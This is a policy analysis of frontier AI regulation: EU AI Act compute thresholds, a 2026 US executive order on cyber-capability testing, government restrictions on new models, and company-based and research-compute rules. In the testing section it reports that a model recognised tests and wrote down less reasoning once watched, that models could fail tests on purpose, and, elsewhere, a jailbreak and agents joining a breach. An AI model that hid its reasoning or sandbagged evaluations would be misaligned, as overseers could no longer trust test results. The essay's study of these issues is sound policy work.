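Some of these decisions may have been made in private. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, so the AI Office must have a working idea of which providers those are.

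Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information from the Commission. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The recipients included Chinese firms, and in October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the Commission was reviewing the replies. The Commission uses these requests to gather evidence, and sending one does not mean that it has found a breach.

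The threshold has been under discussion since at least July 2025, when the Commission planned to brief national governments on updating it. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

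The EU amended the Act that summer through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus is best known for postponing the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on how people use AI, until December 2027 or August 2028 (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). The Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks no amendments and still gives the threshold as 10^25.

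### A frontier model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a company releases a language model in the EU that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and performs as well as the best models available. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash comes close to fitting this description.

The model is far above 10^23 FLOP and generates text, so the ordinary duties for general-purpose models apply at once. If the developer releases the parameters under a qualifying licence, the only ones that apply are a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The developer also has to track its compute after release, because any further training it does itself adds to the total. It could use another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, one and a half times the original amount, before reaching the threshold.

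It is unclear whether the systemic-risk duties also apply at once. Article 51 gives systemic-risk status to any model with high-impact capabilities, and a frontier model matches the most advanced models by definition. But the Commission still has to specify how to measure those capabilities. Under its guidelines, only compute can trigger the duty to notify until a delegated act adds other tests. The company can therefore reasonably choose not to notify the Commission. However, the guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could interpret the Act differently.

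The AI Office would have to learn of the model in some other way, most obviously from benchmark results or the developer's technical report. DeepSeek, for example, publishes enough for anyone to estimate its training compute. The scientific panel could also send an alert, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. None of these is as dependable as a notification, and a secretive developer whose model does better at dangerous tasks than on public tests could escape notice for some time.

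The Commission would have to gather evidence before designating the model. It can demand documents from the provider and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model. Low compute would count against designation, while strong benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and many users would count in favour. The systemic-risk duties would start only once the Commission had told the provider of its decision.

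By then the model would have been on the market for weeks or months. With a compute threshold, a regulator can be notified before training begins, but most of the evidence for designation appears after release. This delay matters most when the developer has published the parameters, because the Commission can order the provider to withdraw the model from the market but can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

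### Who has to prove the case

As compute needs fall, more frontier models will resemble this example. The Commission could designate them one at a time, but it would have to find each model and build a case. Or it could lower the threshold, so that developers have to come forward and argue for an exemption. One advantage of a lower threshold for a regulator with few staff is that developers would produce most of the evidence. But it would also bring in many weaker models, and the Commission has to assess every exemption request, and give reasons and hear the provider before refusing one.

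The AI Office has few staff for either approach. It had 145 employees in July 2026, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). If the forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is correct, there will be more than four models for each current member of the safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This is sensible, but it makes the office more likely to overlook a new provider.

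Raising the threshold, as France and Germany wanted, would ease the burden on the AI Office and smaller developers, but it would also make designation far more important. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, and the Commission would have to designate the frontier models among them individually. As far as is publicly known, it has not yet designated any model, so it would be unwise to rely so heavily on that power before showing that it works. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds every three to six months, and the EU's figure dates from 2023.

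The Act is also better suited to finding the strongest models than to controlling a fixed danger. The Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level, so the standard rises as the best models improve. If today's frontier models can help someone make a biological weapon, a small model may be able to do the same in two years without being among the most advanced. If that model exceeded the threshold, its provider would have grounds for an exemption. If it didn't, the Commission would struggle to designate it unless it had many users.

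This flexibility makes it harder for developers to predict whether they will be regulated. In California, a company can add up its FLOP and know which side of the threshold it is on. In the EU, a company at 4 × 10^24 FLOP has to guess how its model will compare with rivals' models, how the Commission will weigh seven criteria, and whether a delegated act will move the threshold before release. The uncertainty is tolerable because the duties that follow designation are mostly testing, reporting and security, which the developer of a frontier model should be doing anyway. Companies below the threshold can also prepare by adopting the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, though small firms will find such preparation harder to afford than large ones.

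## The US executive order of June 2026: testing capability instead

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sorts AI models by what they can do. It doesn't mention training compute, which is the EU AI Act's starting point. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to need special handling. Within a month, before that process existed, the government had restricted the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI by other means.

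### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare two things. One was a classified benchmarking process, with tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.

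The other was a voluntary framework for developers:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model, which may still be in development, meets the threshold.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

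Earlier drafts had reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could run the government's review alongside their other preparations and release on schedule.

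The design resembles Toner's adaptation buffer, since defenders can use a powerful model before attackers do. The order also created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

But the tests cover only cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping to design a pathogen would not qualify. Taking part is also voluntary, and the order prohibits interpreting its section on frontier models as authorizing a mandatory licence.

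*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the agencies had met their deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. More than a month later, the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that "covered frontier model" still had no public definition. Outsiders therefore have almost no evidence on whether the framework works.

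### The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also offered trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without Fable's safeguards. Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards (a jailbreak) and have it search for software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using either model. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

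*The AI Landscape* (aicentral, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the directive using export controls. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. This probably explains why a measure against hacking restricted access by nationality. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic built a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations.

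OpenAI received a request instead of an order. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by Sol, to about twenty government-vetted organisations. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The public release followed on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

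| Step | What the government did | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, spring 2026 | Asked Anthropic not to widen access | None specific; a request |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Barred access for non-citizens | Export controls |
| GPT-5.6, late June | Asked OpenAI to limit the release and approved customers | None specific; a request |
| Covered frontier models, from August | Invites developers to give up to 30 days' access | The June order; voluntary |

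The first row comes from Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model's deployment.

Officials described these powers inconsistently. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Eight days later a White House official said that no permission for GPT-5.6 was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the official said the June order bars any mandatory licensing. But the order only prevents anyone from using its section on frontier models to create a licensing requirement. It does not affect powers under other laws, such as export controls.

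A request is also hard to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor's model off the market. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the use of existing powers a "backdoor licensing regime" (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently announced a move to OpenAI, complained that it had no consistent rules. Hashim agreed that standards were missing but was glad that the government was acting at all.

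In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the White House would have intervened without the order, and that the order was a step towards formalising what it was already doing. The dates support him, because the framework did not yet exist in June and neither intervention could have been based on it. Both interventions show what happens when officials react to a capability without agreed tests, so they are a poor guide to how agreed tests would perform.

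### What a capability trigger gains

A capability trigger is a rule that applies once a model shows a specified ability in tests, whether that ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, a teacher model's answers or long reasoning. If tests showed that a model below the EU's compute threshold, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, could break into well-defended networks, the trigger would apply, and nobody would have to argue about whose compute to count.

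The trigger also exempts large models that turn out to be harmless. A regulator can tie it to a fixed level of danger, whereas the EU's standard rises as the most advanced models improve.

The US government has kept secret whether its threshold is fixed in this way. Sacks wrote that the framework should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to incremental versions of existing models. The order contains no such phrase, but if the NSA follows his reading, a small model that matched Fable 5 a year later would not count as a step change, and the framework would lose its main advantage over a compute threshold.

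Developers can also release models without ever asking for a test. DeepSeek, for example, can publish a model's parameters without consulting the NSA. thezvi expected openly available models to reach Mythos's level within about a year. He thought the US government could keep most businesses from using them, but could not stop a determined person from running one at home or renting a server in China. A capability trigger formally applies to such a model, but once its parameters are public, enforcement can do little more than slow its spread.

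### Testing starts after training

Training compute can be estimated in advance, but a test has to wait until the model exists. By then, thieves may have had months to steal the parameters, and employees may already be using the model for research. The Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, shows that a model can do damage before its developer offers it to any partner. The order's 30 days are tied to release, so they give no protection during this earlier period.

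Testing unfinished versions would help, and the order allows developers to submit models still under development. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki's proposed industry limits would use perplexity along with other measurements. Developers can calculate perplexity from a model's loss during training, so it gives an earlier warning than a hacking test, but a less specific one, as Kaplan's objection to limits on loss implies.

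### How much a result depends on the test

The same model can pass or fail depending on how testers run it. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, tested two versions of Mythos Preview on simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. The later version solved one network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before, including the earlier version. thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes the institute's warning that later iterations of one model can change estimates of what the best models can do. Both versions had the same name, so the difference between them is a serious problem for Sacks's exemption of incremental versions.

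Testing a model only a few times can also miss a real ability. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. An attacker who can try 50 times has a 99.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To find out what an attacker could achieve, testers have to allow many attempts, or estimate the success rate on parts of the task and calculate the overall rate from those.

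The same goes for the amount of reasoning. On some tasks, the UK institute limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which Anthropic's Logan Graham described as deliberately low. That many tokens would cost about $1.50 at the off-peak price of DeepSeek's October model, and a criminal group could easily spend a thousand times as much. Testers also have to decide which tools to provide and whether to test the model with or without its safeguards. Fable 5 would have got very different results with working safeguards than after Amazon's jailbreak.

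Even with perfect measurements, regulators would have to choose where to put the threshold. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The uncertainty ran from 8.5 to 55 hours because METR had too few tasks of that length. Figures that thezvi quotes put the task length below 4 hours at an 80 percent success rate and below 5 minutes at 99 percent. If hacking results followed the same pattern, a law covering models that can do eight hours of skilled hacking would apply to Mythos Preview at a required success rate of 50 percent but not at 80 percent. The 50 percent standard is better for attacks that someone can safely repeat.

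Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning once it learned that somebody was reading it. This problem is worst for tests of whether a model will behave well. Tests of hacking skill are more reliable, because a model that breaks into the network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model could recognise the test and fail on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

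### Contesting a secret standard

The order keeps the whole hacking test process classified, apart from assessments that officials choose to share with developers and researchers. There are good reasons to keep some of the test secret, since developers could train for published tasks and a published list of failures would help attackers choose a model.

Anthropic called the Fable 5 jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other models already on the market. Outsiders could not check this comparison because the government had not published its own standard. The NSA now sets the threshold and also decides which models exceed it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside can catch its errors. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer would have to base any challenge on some other law.

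The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. Both changes seem worth the extra time they would take. The government could also publish the required success rate, the budget for each attempt and the kinds of network involved, while keeping the tasks secret.

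### The exchange between Achiam and Shavit

Someone still has to choose which models to test. In June 2026 Joshua Achiam criticised rules based on training FLOP, while Yo Shavit defended them as protection for smaller models. Achiam had left OpenAI by late July, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

A FLOP threshold burdens large developers, but it also helps small ones confirm that they are exempt. Under a pure capability trigger, a university laboratory can't be sure it is exempt until it has tested its model for dangerous hacking skills, which takes money and expertise it may not have. Under a FLOP threshold, the laboratory can find out by multiplying three numbers.

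Achiam's side of the argument has grown stronger as methods have improved, because the protection covers small models whether or not they are harmless. A FLOP rule exempts models like the cheap ones that have caught up with GPT-4 and the Claude models below California's threshold. Shavit's point still holds as an argument about who should have to prove what. A rule can spare small developers the cost of testing without promising that no small model will ever be tested.

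### A low compute line followed by tests

The obvious compromise is to use a low compute threshold as a filter to select models for testing, then base duties on the results. Supporters of compute thresholds already favoured this approach. In the version that Transformer described in 2024, regulators would start just above GPT-4's training compute and raise the threshold if they found nothing dangerous.

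Raising the selection threshold makes sense while tests find no dangerous abilities. Once a model trained with 10^26 FLOP shows one, the threshold has to come down, because other developers will soon reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute they need falls tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP covers them for about two years. To keep that margin, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 10^23 a year later, when it would cover training runs that a university laboratory could afford. Under this compromise, compute remains a useful way to choose which models to test for a few years, but it will still need to be replaced.

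The number of models is a more immediate problem. thezvi describes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's civilian testing body, as a severely underfunded $15 million pilot programme. Divided among the 165 models forecast to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, that is about $91,000 each. A cheap automated screen before the full tests would leave more money for each model tested in full. In a hypothetical case where 15 of the 165 models are dangerous, and the screen flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others, about 29 models would go on to full testing, with over $500,000 for each. The screen would miss one or two dangerous models. Any reasonably accurate screen would save a lot of money, and one that developers can run themselves would cost a small company little.

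That partly answers an objection from Sacks, who warned in October that an Anthropic-written bill with a threshold of 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His complaint is reasonable if exceeding the threshold means yearly frameworks, reports and penalties. It is much weaker if exceeding the threshold only triggers an automated test, and a developer that passes has no further obligations until it substantially improves the model.

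The largest models need protection against theft before test results are available, so that requirement would still have to apply from the start of a run, based on planned compute. A regulator also needs a way to test a model below the threshold when public benchmarks or user reports suggest it is dangerous, much as the EU can designate such a model. A criterion based on company size could also help select models.

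The law would also need a default for inconclusive results. The people who tested Astra told OpenAI that they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The June order did not require the company to wait. Developers have little reason to help testers get a clear result if they can release a model after an unclear one. But if an unclear result blocks release, officials with secret criteria can hold a model back indefinitely. A published time limit, with extra monitoring and restricted access in the meantime, would reduce both problems, but only an act of Congress could make it binding.

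## Regulating the company instead of the training run

A training-compute threshold and a test of hacking skill both apply to one model at a time. A company-based rule applies to a developer because of its size, spending or activities, whatever the size of any one training run. Some versions keep a compute threshold as one condition among several. Others would make large developers account for all their computing power, including experiments, which can use far more than the final training run of any model they release.

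### The case for company-based rules

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later became a White House adviser, and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should target large developers instead of particular models or uses. Their main reason is that risk arises from everything a developer does, including conduct that rules about the properties of models don't address. For example, a company may guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful model, or it may hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems.

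Combining models can also make them more dangerous. Suppose a company has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a safety review alone, but someone with access to both could use them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about large teams of small models, which a rule that counts each model's compute separately would treat as harmless. A year later, about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

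Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking. Financial regulators base many duties on an institution's size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drugs don't normally change after they leave the factory, so regulators approve them one at a time. A model that people use through a company's service is more like the bank's product, since the company keeps changing both the model and the safeguards around it. The comparison doesn't hold when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because the developer's procedures no longer affect the copies that others have downloaded.

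A company is also easier to define than a model. If each "new model" triggers duties, lawmakers have to decide whether a fine-tuned version counts as new, or a combination of two existing models, or an old model with better tools. The UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Mythos Preview that had the same name but different hacking abilities. Under a company-based rule, the developer could report regularly on any major new ability it had found in any of its models. Companies have unclear boundaries too, but banking and labour law already contain tests for when to treat related firms as one.

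Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that capability triggers give a developer a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new legal duties. A company that already has those duties because of its size gains much less by not looking.

Their sample rule, whose dollar figure is only an illustration, would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. When they wrote, they counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. They leave open what covered firms would have to do, which could range from publishing information to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear power plants do.

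### Small developers and arbitrary numbers

A size test misses a small developer with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer for that case. If only a few firms made such models, a separate company-based rule might cover them. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about making infrastructure harder to attack.

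Regulating companies by size would miss some capable models that cost little to make. Fine-tuning s1 cost about $20 in chip rental, and producing a student model as good at mathematics as R1's largest Qwen student costs about $25,000 once R1 and a base model are free to download. No plausible size test would cover a group with that budget. The sample rule would also exclude the nonprofit Arc Institute's Evo 2, whatever it cost, because the rule covers only models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

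Size tests also need a threshold, and nobody has shown that danger begins at $1 billion of research spending or at 10^26 FLOP. A spending threshold will also go out of date. If the cost of developing a given ability falls tenfold, a company can do for $100 million what used to take $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do, and that legislators can follow changes in spending more easily than changes in training methods. This is a good answer only for a regulator who mainly wants to watch the leading companies.

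Spending can also be hard to measure. Suppose one developer buys $3 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, or $600 million a year. Another rents the same computing power for $1.2 billion a year. Unless the law specifies how to count chip purchases, only the second developer exceeds $1 billion on compute alone.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz favours thresholds based on revenue. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and a young company can be sure it is exempt. But a company may build a dangerous model long before it has much revenue. It can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything, and a developer that releases its model's parameters for free may earn little even if millions of people use the model.

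### Anthropic's proposal

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026 and written mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) combines the two approaches. A developer would have to meet both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

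The table applies this rule and three simpler ones to five hypothetical developers. It counts only the compute each developer uses itself.

| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | AI revenue | AI research spending | 10^25 FLOP alone | $500 million revenue alone | $1 billion research alone | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | covered | covered | covered | covered |
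| Start-up with one large run | 2 × 10^25 | $30 million | $150 million | covered | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| Research company with no product | 5 × 10^25 | none | $2 billion | covered | exempt | covered | covered |
| Large company with efficient models | 8 × 10^24 | $3 billion | $2 billion | exempt | covered | covered | exempt |
| Small group adapting a downloaded model | 10^22 | none | $1 million | exempt | exempt | exempt | exempt |

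Because a developer has to meet both conditions, Anthropic's rule cannot cover more companies than a plain threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It exempts the start-up, which is the purpose of the size test. But it also exempts a large company whose best models take slightly less compute than the threshold, even though that company has the money and staff to comply. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with less than half of 10^25 FLOP, so this case is realistic. A rule requiring only one of the conditions would cover the large company, but also the start-up.

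Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be as outdated in one year as a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is today, so reviews would need to happen at least annually to keep up.

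Some of a covered developer's duties would extend to the whole company. The developer would have to publish a report on catastrophic risks every six months, covering all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Its security programme would have to protect training methods as well as parameters, and guard against insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought model-based rules would miss these dangers. Within six months of the law's passage, each covered developer would have to engage an independent evaluator with access to its most capable models.

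The framework is weaker on incident reporting. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, so OpenAI would have had much the same grounds for not reporting the Hugging Face breach, which happened a few weeks after Anthropic published the framework.

### Does a line at 10^25 burden small firms?

David Sacks objected in November that a US threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers. A month earlier, he had predicted that Anthropic's bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

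The objection about small firms is wrong about the June framework. Renting the chips to train a model with 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million, less than 2 percent of the $1 billion in research spending that would bring a company under the rule. A small firm could train several such models a year and remain exempt. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as the companies the rule would cover, with Meta as a possible fifth.

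Sacks has a better case about what may happen later. The $500 million threshold rises with inflation but not with the growth of the industry. The framework's scope provisions also leave "AI-derived revenue" undefined. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a product that earns $2 billion a year, its AI revenue could be the whole $2 billion or only the extra amount customers pay for the assistant. Almost any company of that size could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, so in a few years the rule could cover dozens of companies, though they would still be large. His objection would be much stronger against a bill that kept the 10^25 FLOP threshold and dropped the size test.

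The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, sets thresholds of $100 million in compute costs and $500 million in revenue. At $2.80 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If chips become twice as cost-effective, it pays for 10^26. A dollar threshold therefore rises in FLOP terms as computing gets cheaper, which keeps small developers exempt. California's vetoed 2024 bill had a $100 million threshold for the same reason, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount. But cheaper computing and better training methods both reduce the cost of a given capability, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts increasingly capable models.

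Any of these federal rules would have to get past a president who opposes binding AI regulation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that shutdown requirements could win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, but thinks it would be hard to win them for stricter rules. Anthropic doesn't want Congress to override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed five elements in late November that he thinks any effective AI law needs, and again opposed broad overrides of state laws.

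### The compute behind a small training run

The final training run is often a small part of the cost of developing a model. Researchers try new designs, mixtures of data and ways of rewarding the model, discard most of them, and repeat the promising ones at larger scale. Research compute is the computation a developer uses for such experiments and for automated research, excluding the final run.

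Spending compute on research can reduce the compute needed for the final training run. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^26 FLOP on experiments and finds a method that cuts the final run from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Under a law that counts only the final run, the developer's compute falls tenfold, although its total compute is about five times what the original run would have needed.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. About $5 billion of this went to research and development, and most of that paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. At $2.80 per chip-hour, $5 billion would pay for 26 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

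Casper and colleagues would count the compute used on abandoned versions of a model toward that model's total, but many experiments don't belong to any one model. If a developer finds a better way to filter data, every model it trains afterwards may benefit, and there is no obvious rule for dividing the experiments' compute among those models. Counting the whole company's compute avoids this problem.

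Automated research makes it even harder to assign compute to particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a model above a compute threshold helps discover a new design that the developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. A law could add some of the older model's compute to the new one's total, but officials would have to decide how much of the discovery was due to people, and decide again if the new model found a further improvement.

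OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A thousand researchers at that rate would use $600 million of AI a year, not counting the experiments their agents start. The computing cost is lower because list prices include a profit margin. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models, so people still do much of the work.

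*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes OpenAI's evidence as similar to, but less alarming than, a report suggesting that AI had greatly sped up development at Anthropic. A count of training compute may leave out all the compute that agents use for research, so a regulator who looks only at training runs could see them shrink while the company's research accelerates.

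### California's plan to disclose and cap research compute

California's November report covers regulating the company instead of the training run. The governor announced that the state wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

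Wiblin, who supports the plan, says companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could then cap that share if it judged that the risk had become unacceptable.

Disclosure would be useful even if California never imposed a cap. Officials now have almost no regular information about research compute, and a rise in its share from 10 to 40 percent within a year would be an early sign of faster progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also put more transparency about automated research first, because they aren't sure that the benefits of slowing that research would outweigh the harm. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes that the government later specify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous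 and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safer work, such as spreading the benefits of existing AI.

"AI doing AI research" will be hard to define. Suppose a person chooses an experiment, an agent writes the code, and the experiment runs on 1,000 chips for a week. If only the agent's own computation counts, the reported share will be tiny. If the experiment counts as well, nearly all research at a company like OpenAI may soon qualify, since agents help with most of it. The same company could report 2 percent under the first definition and 60 percent under the second.

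A cap on the share of a company's compute used for automated research also allows the amount to grow. Under a 20 percent cap, a company with a million chips can use 200,000 for this research. If it triples its chips, it can use 600,000.

None of this is law. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work with the Legislature on the report's recommendations, according to Hashim and colleagues. But Wiblin points out that when Becerra welcomed the report, he named safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, and left out the cap on recursive self-improvement. Wiblin also thinks companies might challenge the rules in court, for example by arguing that they restrict free speech or regulate activity outside California.

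### How an auditor could check the figures

The day before California released its report, Dean and Larsen (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a method for measuring what a company does with its chips. Their paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposes four steps.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. A research job also needs a record of its code and data, and of any agent that started it.
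2. **Classification.** People and AI systems sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and the rates it used to convert between chips.
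4. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Because the log links each experiment to the agent that started it, a regulator could calculate California's share under either definition of automated research. Dean and Larsen instead count all work that improves capabilities, whether people or AI systems do it, including projects that also improve safety. Their measure covers more than California's proposed cap, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how much of an experiment was the agent's work.

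Their example of a company under no restrictions looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen count the answers used in training as capability work, so their total for capability work is 66 percent. In their example of a company that has slowed down, capability work falls to 20 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent.

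The rate used to convert between chips can affect these shares. Suppose a company runs research for 100,000 hours on new chips and serves customers for 100,000 hours on H100s. If each new chip does the work of three H100s, research takes 75 percent of the compute. If the company counts each new chip as only two H100s, it will report 67 percent. Outsiders can notice such an error if the company publishes its conversion rates.

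The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If misclassified projects account for 10 percent of the category's compute, the chance that at least one of them appears in the sample is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 percent. If they account for 2 percent, the chance is 45 percent, though repeating the sample every two weeks would soon raise it. An expert would still have to recognise from the description that the project was misclassified.

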